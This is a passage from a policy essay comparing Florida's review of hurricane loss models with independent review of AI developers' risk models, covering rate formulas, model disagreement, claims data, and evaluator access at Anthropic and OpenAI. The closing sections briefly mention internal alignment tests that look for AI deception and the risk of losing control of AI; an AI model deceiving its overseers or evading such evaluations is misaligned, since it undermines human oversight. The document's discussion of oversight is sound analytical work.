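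State Farm's case best shows what the office disputes. Insurance Journal reported that the office had three objections: State Farm had not shown that its net reinsurance costs were reasonable, its allowance for profit and contingencies was questionable, and it had added a charge for the hurricane risk it kept instead of reinsuring. About two weeks before State Farm filed, Senate Bill 2860 had repealed the provision allowing that charge. All three objections concern amounts that an insurer adds to the losses the model projects.

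Under the current hearing rules in the Florida Statutes (2024), the judge considers, among other questions, whether the profit factor and the cost of reinsurance are reasonable or excessive. The judge may recommend approving, modifying or rejecting the rate change. The office then issues the final order in its own case, and the insurer can appeal to a court.

It is unclear whether any court has decided how far the office may question an accepted model. The statute does not settle whether the office could reject a filing only because another accepted model would produce a lower loss estimate. The insurer would argue that it had used a model as the law requires, while the office could argue that choosing that model was an unreasonable judgment.

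### From loss cost to premium

A rate is the price per unit of insurance, and the premium is what the customer pays. Suppose a house is insured for $300,000. If model A produces a loss cost of $4.00 per $1,000 of insurance, the expected hurricane loss is 300 × $4.00, or $1,200 a year. If model B produces a loss cost of $5.50, it is $1,650.

The insurer also has to cover other losses, expenses and reinsurance, and it needs a profit. Some of these costs are fixed amounts, while others, such as agents' commissions, are a share of the premium. A common formula is:

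premium = (expected losses + net cost of reinsurance + fixed expenses) / (1 − share of premium for commissions, taxes and profit)

The net cost of reinsurance is the price the insurer pays minus the amount it expects to get back in an average year. Only the net cost belongs in the formula because the expected hurricane losses already include the part that reinsurers will pay. Adding the full price would count that part twice.

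The example below uses a profit factor of 3.9 percent of the premium. In 2008, the office told legislators that it generally considered this factor reasonable. The other figures are invented.

| Part of the yearly premium | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected hurricane losses | $1,200 | $1,650 |
| Other expected losses, such as fire and theft | $900 | $900 |
| Net cost of reinsurance | $700 | $700 |
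| Fixed expenses | $400 | $400 |
| Commissions and taxes, 16.1 percent of premium | $644 | $735 |
| Profit and contingencies, 3.9 percent of premium | $156 | $178 |
| **Premium** | **$4,000** | **$4,563** |

Model B's loss cost is 37.5 percent higher, but the premium rises by only 14 percent because hurricane losses make up less than a third of it. The premium rises by $563, more than the $450 increase in expected loss, because commissions, taxes and profit rise with the premium.

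The table simplifies by holding the net cost of reinsurance constant. Suppose the insurer pays $1,100 for reinsurance and expects $400 back under model A. Model B predicts larger losses, so the insurer might expect $550 back. If the reinsurer's price stayed the same, the net cost would fall from $700 to $550, and the premium under model B would be $4,375.

Accepted models also affect the premium indirectly. Insurers pay premiums to the Catastrophe Fund that depend on accepted models, and they may pass on the full amount to policyholders. They may also pass on reasonable costs of other reinsurance that does not duplicate the fund's coverage.

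Probable maximum losses affect how much reinsurance an insurer can buy at its customers' expense. The office may not reject a rate as excessive solely because the insurer bought enough reinsurance to cover its estimated 1-in-250 loss. If that estimate is $800 million under one model and $1.1 billion under another, an insurer using the second can buy $300 million more coverage without facing this objection. The office can still argue that the insurer paid too much for the reinsurance, as it did in State Farm's case.

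Filings must also include discounts for features that reduce wind damage, such as shutters. According to Florida Senate staff, the office based these discounts on a 2002 study by the modeling organization Applied Research Associates. Until 2007 the office let insurers offer discounts about 59 percent lower than the study indicated. It then required the full discounts unless an insurer justified different ones with its own detailed study.

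An insurer must file separate rates for hurricane coverage and for all other coverage. In *Fla. Stat. 627.0629*, the legislature says it required this to give consumers more information about their premiums and greater assurance that the hurricane portion is lawful.

### Choosing among accepted models

Insurers can use any accepted model, but until July 2023 they could use only one in each filing. Some in the industry complained that a single model could skew a rate request. Hugh Willoughby, then the commission's meteorologist, told Insurance Journal that the old limit may have been meant to prevent "model-shopping", in which an insurer looks for a model that supports a higher rate. But he welcomed the use of more models, and said their loss projections could differ by as much as 50 percent.

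The legislature had already allowed averages in narrower cases. A 2016 law let Citizens combine the public model's results with those of private models, according to the Florida Senate. Insurers could also use a straight average in flood filings.

Under the 2023 law, an insurer may use a straight average of model results, which counts each model equally, or a weighted average. It must use the same average throughout Florida. The following invented example shows why this statewide rule matters, using two regions with equal amounts of insured property.

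| Method | Loss cost, south | Loss cost, north | Statewide average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | $6.00 | $1.00 | $3.50 |
| Model B | $5.00 | $2.00 | $3.50 |
| Straight average of both | $5.50 | $1.50 | $3.50 |
| Higher model in each region | $6.00 | $2.00 | $4.00 |

The two models give the same statewide loss, but an insurer that could use the higher estimate in each region would raise its statewide total by 14 percent. The rule prevents this selection when an insurer averages models.

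An insurer that uses a weighted average must also give the office an actuarial justification showing that the resulting rate is reasonable, adequate and fair. Oddly, the statute requires no separate justification for using the higher model alone, even though that gives a higher expected loss. For the $300,000 house, the expected loss is $1,425 with a straight average of $4.00 and $5.50, $1,560 with 80 percent of the weight on the higher model, and $1,650 with the higher model alone.

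With six accepted models, an insurer can use any single model or any of 57 unweighted averages of two or more, and weighted averages add further options. Averaging can reduce the influence of one model's errors, but an insurer that tries many combinations before filing can still choose the one that suits it best.

Several things limit this freedom. The office can question the insurer's judgment and compare the filing with the public model, and executives must certify the filing under oath. Licensing several models costs money. An insurer that picks the highest estimate may lose customers to cheaper competitors, but competition can also lead an insurer to pick the lowest estimate and charge too little to pay claims after a major hurricane.

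These limits are weaker than the controls on the models. The commission's audit can establish that each model meets the standards, but the office cannot learn from it why an insurer chose one accepted model over another. Selective choices would be easier to spot if a rule required insurers to explain any change of model and report results from every accepted model they have licensed. The rule would add little work for insurers that already run several models.

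### Other states and California

A former member of the commission wrote in Property Insurance Coverage Law's *Hurricane Models and SB 408* that most states "simply accept" models approved in Florida. The post doesn't name any states, so it is better evidence of general practice than of any particular state's rules.

Other states can reasonably rely on Florida's review for the parts of a model that all states share, such as the software and much of the method for simulating storms. They have less reason to rely on it for local results, because the commission examines losses in Florida and does not fully review changes that affect only other states. Acceptance is therefore weak evidence that a model uses the right damage curves for houses in Louisiana or the right terrain for the Carolinas.

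California took longer than Florida to let insurers use models of future losses, in its case from wildfires, to set rates. In June 2023, Michael Wara of the Woods Institute for the Environment linked insurers' retreat from writing new policies in California to rules that based rates on past losses, according to Insurance Journal. The state adopted rules for wildfire models in 2024 and cleared the first models in 2025. Its Department of Insurance both reviews the models and regulates rates, while Florida divides these jobs between the commission and the office.

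California's arrangement makes it easier for the same staff to examine both a model and how an insurer uses it. Florida's commission votes on a model before any particular price increase depends on it, so there is less pressure to judge the science by the resulting premiums.

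## How accepted models compare with each other and with real losses

Accepted models often give different loss estimates for the same ZIP code, and comparisons with losses from real hurricanes can reveal only large errors, so acceptance is not strong evidence that a model is accurate.

### How much the models disagree

Heitfield collected the loss costs that seven accepted models projected for each Florida ZIP code. Modeling organizations publish these figures in their submissions, assuming no deductible. He averaged the figures for wood-frame and masonry houses. The models generally ranked ZIP codes by risk in a similar order, but the match was weaker than he expected. In a couple of models, loss costs rose very steeply from north to south, while in others they rose more gradually. The models also differed in how much higher loss costs were on the coast than inland.

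To show how large the differences were, Heitfield divided the ZIP codes into four groups by risk. In the riskiest group, the lowest estimates were similar to the average estimates for the second-riskiest group. An insurer using the model with the lowest estimates could therefore treat a ZIP code in the riskiest quarter of the state as if it were in the second-riskiest.

He measured disagreement by the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the models' estimates divided by their average. Suppose seven models give one ZIP code loss costs of $3, $4, $4, $5, $5, $6 and $8 (invented figures). The average is $5 and the standard deviation is about $1.50, so the coefficient of variation is 30 percent. The highest estimate is 2.7 times the lowest.

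Models may agree more closely on statewide totals than on local losses, because a model that estimates higher losses than others in Miami can estimate lower ones in Pensacola. But homeowners' premiums depend on where their homes are, so local disagreement matters even when the statewide totals match.

A spread between models also puts a lower limit on their errors. If one model's estimate is twice another's, then at best the true figure lies between them, with the high model 41 percent too high and the low one 29 percent too low. Hugh Willoughby, when he was the commission's meteorologist, said models differed by up to 50 percent. At that difference, the best case is 22 percent too high and 18 percent too low. Acceptance therefore cannot mean that every model is within, say, 10 percent of the true figure.

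These comparisons work only if every model uses the same set of houses. Guy Carpenter (2024), a reinsurance broker, found that when insurers moved to version 23 of Moody's model, their modeled losses tended to rise more than Moody's had indicated. Moody's had assumed a larger share of newer, better-built homes in its industry-wide data, which held down the increase, but the age of the houses in most insurers' portfolios had not changed.

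### Why they disagree

Because all seven models used the same storm records and similar information about buildings, Heitfield attributed most of the disagreement to the modelers' methods and judgments.

Applied Research Associates described its 2023 model as the first accepted one to account for climate change. Karen Clark & Company's announcement from the same cycle, *KCC US Hurricane Model Version 4.0 Certified by the Florida Commission*, described an analysis of how warming had affected hurricane intensity since 1900. The table compares five models accepted since 2023. The entry for Impact Forecasting, which belongs to the insurance broker Aon, comes from The Capitolist's *Florida commission greenlights Aon's updated hurricane risk insurance projection model* (2023).

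| Model | Accepted | Treatment of climate |
|---|---|---|
| Applied Research Associates, HurLoss 11.0 | 2023 | estimates risk in the current climate instead of the long-term average |
| Karen Clark & Company 4.0 | 2023 | shifts the storms toward more severe hurricanes |
| Impact Forecasting | 2023 | uses sea-surface temperatures as well as the hurricane record |
| Verisk 3.0.0 | 2025 | no adjustment |
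| Florida Public Hurricane Loss Model 8.3 | 2025 | no adjustment |

The standards allow all of these choices, so some disagreement follows directly from the rules.

Even a small change in the storm record can affect losses. The latest version of the public model added the hurricanes of 2022 and 2023, including Ian, Nicole and Idalia, which made landfall in Florida. According to Florida International University, loss costs for the model's reference houses changed by about 7 percent because of changes in the hazard module, while the damage curves for those houses stayed the same. The university called these differences minor, but the commission would suspend an accepted model if an error changed a loss cost by that much.

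In a 2004 study in the *Bulletin of the American Meteorological Society*, Charles Watson and Mark Johnson combined components of models and compared the results to find which components cause disagreement. Comparing finished models cannot show this. Three wind models and three damage curves, for example, can be combined into nine complete models. If changing the wind model raises the loss cost from $3 to $6, while changing the damage curve raises it only from $3 to $3.50, the wind model is the main source of disagreement.

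The commission's review does not allow this kind of exchange, because each organization submits a complete model and keeps its code. Form S-6 comes closest because it prescribes the same storms for every model, but each organization still runs its own wind and damage modules together.

### The 2007 comparison for the legislature

The commission has compared accepted models directly at least once. In 2007 the Florida House of Representatives investigated the hurricane models used in the state, and its speaker, Marco Rubio, asked the commission to compare the public model with the four private models it had already accepted. Those four came from Applied Research Associates and the companies now called Verisk, Cotality and Moody's. Colodny Fass' *Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology's Report To Speaker Rubio* (2007) gives the background.

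When Rubio made the request, regulators were already using the public model to check insurers' rate filings, although the commission had not yet reviewed it. Insurers had to justify their rates with reviewed models. Florida law required the public model to be submitted to the commission by March 1, 2007, and let regulators keep using it unless the commission found it inaccurate or unreliable. The commission accepted the model that summer and discussed the comparison report by teleconference on November 5.

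A comparison like this explains why one company's loss cost for a county is twice a competitor's. Auditors do not have to explain such differences in the ordinary review, where they ask whether each model meets the standards and why its results have changed since the last version.

### What disagreement costs homeowners

Heitfield also tested whether premiums are higher where the models disagree more. He combined the loss costs with average premiums from the US Treasury's Federal Insurance Office for 560 Florida ZIP codes. These cover 76 percent of the state's population but leave out many rural areas, especially in the Panhandle.

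His regressions controlled for expected losses, house prices, income and population density. He compared ZIP codes with one another, and also compared each ZIP code between 2019 and 2021, which removes the effect of anything about a place that stays the same. In both comparisons, higher premiums accompanied more disagreement. He estimated that if disagreement had been 10 percent lower in 2021, a typical homeowner would have paid $50 to $90 less that year.

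There are two likely reasons. Insurers may dislike uncertainty and plan for the worst estimate, or they may use the highest accepted model to justify a higher price. The table summarizes Heitfield's theoretical model of what happens when the highest available estimate rises.

| What limits the premium | Insurers that use their own best estimate | Insurers that plan for the worst estimate |
|---|---|---|
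| nothing, or a limit too high to matter | no change | premium rises |
| a markup over the regulator's model | no change | no change |
| a markup over the model the insurer chose | premium rises | premium rises |

If the regulator allows a 20 percent markup over the losses an insurer's model projects, an insurer whose model projects $1,200 a year can charge $1,440, and one whose model projects $1,650 can charge $1,980. If the regulator instead applies the markup to its own estimate of $1,300, both can charge at most $1,560. Heitfield thinks Florida probably mixes the two methods. His data cannot separate the two reasons, because insurers would behave the same way in both cases once the regulator's limit applied.

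The timing of the data weakens the result. Heitfield describes seven models as approved in both 2019 and 2021. The commission accepted seven under each of the 2019 and 2021 standards but only six under the 2017 standards, so these years probably refer to the standards. If so, the commission accepted the model versions that produced the loss costs about two years after those dates, too late for insurers to have used them in the rate filings behind the premiums he studied. This weakens the comparison over time more than the comparison between ZIP codes, because models that disagreed about a place in one version probably disagreed about it in the previous one.

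#### The Brookings study of changes over time

*Pricing Climate Risk* (2026), a Brookings paper by Boomhower and colleagues, covers changes in loss estimates and premiums over nearly two decades. The Nelson Institute's announcement of a talk by co-author Ben Collier, also titled *Pricing Climate Risk* (2026), summarizes the data and findings. The researchers used estimates from the hurricane models, along with rate filings from insurers that represented 70 percent of the market.

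Between 2006 and 2023, expected hurricane losses per property rose by 50 percent, while hurricane premiums rose by more than 200 percent. Premiums per dollar of expected loss therefore at least doubled.

The researchers measured how premiums respond to the models by using the dates when modeling organizations released updates. An update can change a house's expected loss overnight while the house and the weather stay the same, which makes it easier to separate the model's effect from other changes over time. The researchers estimated that each additional dollar of expected loss raised the hurricane premium by $3.90. Risk Market News' *Risky Science Podcast* gives the paper's estimate as roughly $5, and the reason for the difference is unclear.

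Both figures are far above the ordinary cost of commissions, taxes and profit. The researchers think the extra cost comes from Florida's reliance on local insurers that cannot spread their risk widely, combined with the changing price of reinsurance. A higher loss estimate may lead such an insurer to buy more reinsurance or pay more for it.

Because premiums can rise by more than expected losses, the commission's review matters more than it would if only loss costs were considered. An error just large enough to suspend a model might add $18 a year to the expected loss on a house and, at $3.90 per dollar of expected loss, about $70 to the premium. If the same ratio applied to differences between accepted models, a $450 gap in expected losses would become a gap of about $1,750 in premiums. That is a big assumption, because the study measured model updates over time, and an insurer's reinsurance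 cost may not depend on which model it chose for its rate filing.

Expected losses can rise because houses cost more to rebuild or because modelers reassessed old storms, as well as because of the climate, so the 50 percent increase can't be attributed to climate alone. The study also measures how insurers respond to an estimate, not whether the estimate is right.

### Modeled losses and actual storms

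Claims from past hurricanes are the best available check on a damage estimate. The table is based on claims that Florida International University used for its public model. It covers personal residential policies, excluding manufactured homes, for six storms in 2004 and 2005. The last two columns are calculated from the university's totals.

| Storm | Policies | Claims per 1,000 policies | Average loss per policy |
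|---|---|---|---|
| Charley (2004) | 1,505,687 | 95 | $1,311 |
| Frances (2004) | 1,544,965 | 79 | $869 |
| Jeanne (2004) | 1,736,922 | 56 | $406 |
| Dennis (2005) | 1,723,551 | 5 | $28 |
| Katrina (2005) | 1,752,216 | 5 | $39 |
| Wilma (2005) | 1,793,432 | 51 | $850 |

The Katrina figures cover only the storm's damage in Florida, before it reached Louisiana. A model that predicted similar losses for Charley and Dennis would be wrong, since Charley cost these insurers more than 40 times as much per policy.

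The university counts 10.4 million personal residential policies in its full set of claims data, but it counts a policy again for each storm. About 97 percent of the total comes from these six hurricanes, which struck within 15 months. Few houses built under the statewide building code of 2002 existed by then, so the claims provide little evidence about how modern houses perform. The public model gives ordinary houses built in 2004 and 2019 the same loss costs.

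The modelers used newer storms, including Irma and Michael, to check their wind estimates. These checks cannot show whether the model predicts the right amount of damage from a wind of 130 miles per hour.

#### Two ways to use claims

Modeling organizations disagree about how closely a model should match claims. Florida International University bases its damage curves on engineering simulations and uses claims to calibrate and check them. It does not look for a close statistical fit, because claims data have many problems and vary between storms and between companies. Moody's RMS advertised how closely version 23 matched industry losses from the hurricanes of 2016 to 2020, which include Michael but not Ian.

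A close match between modeled and actual losses may only show that the modelers adjusted their curves to the storms used in the comparison. A modeler who doesn't expect a close match can blame the claims data for a discrepancy that the model caused. According to Guy Carpenter, users of the previous version of Moody's model had adjusted its losses to close the gap with their own results. Florida law prohibits such adjustments in rate filings, so a homeowner's premium may depend on figures that the insurer corrects when it manages its own risk.

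#### What counts as the actual loss

The reported loss from a hurricane is also partly an estimate. Aon put insured losses from Ian at about $50–55 billion, according to The Capitolist. Models that projected $50 billion and $55 billion would both fall within that range, although they differ by 10 percent.

Losses also keep growing long after a storm. Milliman's *Florida property insurance market ran aground* gives an estimated industry loss of $27 billion from Hurricane Irma in 2017. Of the insurers with more than 0.5 percent of the market when Irma struck, only one failed from 2017 to 2020, but more failed later. Milliman concluded that the models had missed something, and it pointed to lawsuits over claims.

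Whether a model is wrong to omit the cost of lawsuits depends on what it is supposed to estimate, and the commission chose in 2019 to leave that cost out. Suppose a hurricane causes $20 billion of insured damage and lawsuits add $5 billion. A model that projects $20 billion has estimated the damage correctly, but insurers that relied on it alone would be $5 billion short. If the modelers raised their damage curves to match the full $25 billion, the model's projections would be too high once lawmakers or courts reduced the number of lawsuits.

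#### An illogical result in an accepted model

Comparisons with total losses can also fail to reveal errors that affect particular houses. In its 2025 presentation, Florida International University disclosed that its model gave some strong houses in South Florida's high-velocity hurricane zone higher loss costs than medium-strength ones. Under the commission's logic tests, stronger houses should have lower loss costs.

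The university explained that the model treats houses built there in 1998 and 2007 as equally vulnerable. The test specified details such as roof features for the strong house but not for the medium one. When details are unknown, the model averages over several kinds of houses, and in these cases the average was lower than the figure for the strong house. In principle, an owner who supplied more information about a strong house could therefore get a higher loss cost than one who supplied none.

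The model also assumes that an insurer must replace an entire roof when more than 25 percent of it is damaged. Florida removed that requirement in May 2022 for roofs that already met the 2007 building code, but the damage curves do not yet reflect the change. All else equal, this makes the modeled losses too high for many newer roofs. The commission accepted the model in June 2025.

These faults may have little effect on the statewide total, and the university deserves credit for disclosing them publicly. They show that an accepted model can have known errors in how it treats individual houses.

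### Why a few storms cannot confirm a 1-in-100 loss

A few hurricanes can be enough to show that a model's damage estimates are badly wrong. Suppose even a good model typically misses the loss from one storm by a factor of 1.65, projecting, say, $1.65 billion for a storm that costs $1 billion. If its errors are independent, its average error over six storms shrinks to a factor of about 1.23. A model that doubles every loss would stand out over those six storms, but one that is always 20 percent too high would not, because a good model's average could easily be off by that much.

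Six storms in two years provide less information than this calculation assumes, because they hit many of the same houses. An unusual feature of those houses or their insurers would affect the losses from several storms.

Even a perfect match between modeled and actual losses would test only the estimates of damage from storms that happened, not of how often storms happen. The six storms in the table cost roughly $3,500 per policy, or about $1,750 a year over 2004 and 2005. Florida had no landfalls in the next five years, so the average over all seven years is about $500, with no change in the estimates of wind or damage.

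The 1-in-100 loss is even harder to check against real losses. Suppose one model puts the annual chance of a loss of $60 billion or more at 1 percent, and another puts it at 2 percent. The table shows how often such losses would occur in a 125-year record under each model, assuming the years are independent.

| Years with a loss that large | Probability if the yearly chance is 1 percent | Probability if it is 2 percent |
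|---|---|---|
| 0 | 28% | 8% |
| 1 | 36% | 20% |
| 2 | 23% | 26% |
| 3 | 9% | 22% |
| 4 or more | 4% | 24% |

A record with two such years would barely favor either model, even though one model's probability for the loss is twice the other's. A record with none would favor the 1 percent model by about 3.6 to one, which is useful evidence but far from proof. The real record is weaker evidence than the table suggests, because what an old hurricane would cost today is itself a model's estimate.

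### Two readings of the disagreement

A critic could say the commission's standards are too loose. If one accepted model gives a house a loss cost of $3 and another gives it $6, at least one is badly wrong, yet the commission has called both "sufficiently accurate and reliable". If insurers can choose the higher figure, homeowners pay the difference.

The commission's defenders could answer that nobody knows the right figure. The hurricane record is short, scientists disagree about climate adjustments, and few claims exist for the strongest winds. If the state required every insurer to use one model, rate filings would no longer show the disagreement between models, but the loss estimates would be just as uncertain. An error in that model would also skew every insurer's estimates in the same direction, so they could all run short of money after the same storm.

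The defenders are right that most of the disagreement exists because the record cannot settle many of the modelers' choices. But that does not explain outdated roof rules or illogical differences between houses, which modelers could fix without waiting for another hurricane. The critics are also right that the public cannot learn from a letter of acceptance how much the models differ.

The range of estimates from accepted models is also a poor measure of total uncertainty. All the models start from the same federal storm record, so a mistake in that record could make every estimate too low, even if the estimates agreed closely.

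Woodwell Climate Research Center's *Rebuilding Insurance for a Climate Future* (2025) proposes a standard national model for evaluating private ones. Florida already has something similar in its public model. In Heitfield's theory, a regulator that relied only on its own model would stop disagreement among private models from raising premiums. But the public model's damage claims data end in 2005, and its source code is not open, so there is little reason to assume it is more accurate than its competitors. It is more useful as a benchmark that prompts questions than as a replacement for the other models.

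The commission would do better to repeat its 2007 comparison after every review cycle. It could publish each model's loss costs for the same houses and ask modelers with unusually high or low results to explain them. The auditors already ask why a model has changed since its last version, so asking why it differs from the others would be a modest extension. The main danger is that modelers might shift their estimates toward the middle to avoid questions, which would make the estimates look more certain without making them more accurate. To limit this, the commission should ask for reasons without setting a maximum difference.

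## Applying the procedure to AI developers' risk models

Florida's procedure would suit AI harms that happen often enough to be counted, such as ransomware attacks, much better than the unprecedented catastrophes that worry AI regulators most. A commission would also have little to review at first, because developers have published few complete numerical risk models and the main rules for advanced AI do not require any.

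### What there is to review

Researchers outside the AI companies have published some of the most complete risk models. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) contains nine models of AI-assisted cyberattacks. Each divides an attack into steps and estimates how AI changes the number of attackers, how often they attack, how likely they are to succeed and how much harm they do. The estimates depend on an AI system's benchmark scores, so modelers can update them when a better system appears.

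*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) gives the main argument for using numbers. If a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage but yearly losses barely change, reviewers know something is wrong with the model. A prediction that damage will rise "significantly" is much harder to disprove. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) adds that numbers help identify the step where AI contributes most to a risk, but warns that the numbers are only as valid as the assumptions behind them.

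Developers' reports contain numbers, but they tend to state their conclusions about catastrophic risk in words. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research was "very low". METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed the argument and found the evidence inadequate (METR 2026). Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR still agreed with the conclusion because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release. Florida's auditors would have caught the miscounted answer, but their rules would have barred them from giving an opinion on whether the whole argument was appropriate, which was the most useful part of METR's review.

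The public version of Anthropic's August 2026 report estimated that AI was speeding up the company's research by less than a factor of two. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that the private version had a central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. A prescribed public form, like Florida's tables of loss costs, would have shown readers how close the estimate was to two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk was low but said the models might already have crossed the early warning threshold.

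METR also made its own estimate that Anthropic's scores on a capability index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Turning these estimates of speed into expected harm would take further assumptions, just as a hurricane modeler who has estimated the wind must still estimate the damage.

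### What current rules require

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025, comes closest to requiring a risk model. Signing is voluntary but gives developers a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must estimate the probability and severity of the most serious harms, in either numbers or words. They must also let independent evaluators test the AI model, with exceptions such as when they cannot find anyone qualified. The evaluators test what the AI can do but do not have to check the developer's risk calculation.

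California's SB 53, a 2025 law, requires the largest AI developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to summarize their risk assessments when they release a new AI model. They must disclose how much outside evaluators were involved, but the law does not require them to use any. New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, relies on similar plans and on incident reports. Neither law requires a numerical risk model or an outside check of one.

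### Insurance as a precedent

No published proposal for AI appears to name the Florida commission as a precedent, but several borrow from insurance. *Dark Speculation* (2025) uses the compound Poisson process, in which harmful events occur at random at an average rate and each causes a loss of random size. If N events occur in a year and the losses are X₁, X₂ and so on, the total is:

L = X₁ + X₂ + … + X<sub>N</sub>

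As with a hurricane loss cost, the expected yearly loss is the average number of events per year multiplied by the average loss per event. If an event happens once every 50 years on average and causes an average loss of $50 billion (invented figures), the expected loss is $1 billion a year. *Dark Speculation* calls this model simplistic and says the harder problem is the earlier step of imagining what the events could be. Florida's modelers never had that problem because hurricanes were already a familiar hazard.

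*Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product* (2026) proposes using probable maximum loss for AI services, for example to estimate losses when one flaw triggers claims under many contracts at once. Because there have been too few AI catastrophes to estimate how strongly such losses move together, it suggests calibrating the models to cloud outages and similar failures. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) is more pessimistic, because when many companies depend on the same AI model, a failure can hit all of them at once, and a premium large enough to cover the worst case would be more than customers would pay. Hurricanes also damage many houses together, but a reinsurer can spread that risk by covering both Florida and Japan, whereas a failure in a widely used AI model could affect both on the same day.

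*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and Kryś, 2026) calls for independent evaluation, tiered disclosure, and institutions that can maintain and update risk models over time. Florida has had all three for years. But Cotra (2026) worries in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of auditing AI companies is premature, because the companies make no standardized claims that anyone could verify and researchers have no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI.

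Cotra's objection is a good reason to begin with standards. Florida could write its first standards within about a year because every modeler already produced the same kind of output, a dollar figure for insured losses. An AI commission would first have to decide what output developers' risk models should produce, and would probably choose a different one for each kind of harm.

### Access and secrecy in late 2026

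Two developers have recently let outsiders work inside their companies. Anthropic announced on October 15, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had begun giving a six-member METR team roughly the same access as its own risk assessors have. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) lists customer data, legally privileged information and the architecture of Anthropic's models among the exceptions. The company may still share architectural details if they are important for judging a risk.

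On November 16, OpenAI announced pilots with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The terms vary. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's internal alignment tests, which look for behavior such as deception. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

The table compares Florida's rules with Anthropic's terms for METR and OpenAI's terms for Transluce.

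| | Florida | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and Transluce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis | state law and the commission's rules | voluntary agreement | voluntary agreement |
| Choice of reviewers | state staff choose them | Anthropic chooses the evaluator | OpenAI approves each embedded person |
| Access | any code or data behind the model | most internal information, with listed exceptions | selected models, tests and records; OpenAI decides on requests for more |
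| Limits on publication | the modeling organization removes trade secrets | Anthropic decides what falls into agreed categories of secrets | OpenAI may request redactions, and results on internal-only models stay private |
| Who else gets the full findings | commissioners, in a closed meeting | no public body | a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board |
| Effect of a bad review | insurers cannot use the model in rate filings | publicity | publicity |

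In all three arrangements the company has a strong influence over what the public learns. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other AI developers move faster, much as Florida's modelers want to keep their methods from competitors. Anthropic could remove any non-public information from this assessment, whereas its October announcement allowed redactions only in agreed categories. METR had started the work in August, which may explain the difference.

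METR had the right to tell readers whether its findings depended significantly on redacted evidence. The same right would improve Florida's audit reports, which must mark where a passage is missing but can leave readers unsure whether it mattered.

Florida's advantage is that a public body sees the modelers' secrets before deciding. OpenAI's arrangement with Transluce partly matches this, because the full report goes to the board committee. But that committee is part of the organization that controls the developer, while Florida's commissioners do not work for the modelers.

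Apollo Research faces an additional restriction at OpenAI. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) describes a team of six working inside the company for four months. Under terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Apollo cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, though Apollo may disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something. A similar rule in Florida would have weakened the interviews with the experts who certify a model, since the modeling organization could have decided which of their answers reached the report.

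In September, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised access like an employee's. Mowshowitz welcomed the pilots but concluded that they did not fulfill the promise, and NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also described the program as much more restrictive than what Altman had promised. Such promises have no legal force, so a company can narrow them when it writes the contract, whereas Florida's modelers cannot individually renegotiate the commission's rules.

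*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not, because it has close ties to Anthropic, too few staff, and no authority that Anthropic could not revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, but its published criticism of Anthropic's February report is evidence that these ties have not silenced it. The objection about staff is also weaker when METR is compared with Florida. METR spent roughly 140 working days on its October assessment, more than five times the 25 auditor-days that Florida spent at Verisk in 2025. The objection about authority is correct, because METR can embarrass Anthropic but cannot stop it from using or releasing a model.

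### A hypothetical estimate in Florida's procedure

Suppose a developer wants to estimate how much its new AI model would add to ransomware losses in one country (all figures are invented). Without the model, criminals attempt 2,000 attacks a year, 5 percent succeed, and each successful attack costs $2 million, so the yearly loss is $200 million. The developer expects the model to increase the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes and the share of attempts that succeed. It gives each effect a low and a high multiplier, and considers the two values equally likely and the three effects independent.

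| Effect | Low | High | Average | Expected percentage reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of attackers | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 5% |
| Attempts per attacker | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 18% |
| Success rate | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 73% |

The product of the average multipliers is 1.1 × 1.2 × 1.5, or 1.98. This raises the expected loss to $396 million a year, an increase of $196 million.

In its public submission, the developer would disclose the exact version of the AI model, the safeguards that the estimate assumes, and how it turned a benchmark score into a success rate. If experts supplied the multipliers, the developer would also describe how it chose the experts, what it asked them and how much their answers differed. It would have to correct any deficiencies in the submission before the audit.

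**Sensitivity analysis.** The last column of the table uses the same measure as Florida's Form S-6. Knowing the true success rate would remove 73 percent of the variance on average, so the auditors should spend most of their time on that rate. But this result depends on the ranges the developer chooses. If the developer had set the high multiplier for success at 1.2 instead of 2.0, the figure would have fallen to 18 percent, and the most doubtful assumption would have looked unimportant. The commission should therefore prescribe the ranges, as Florida does for most inputs on Form S-6.

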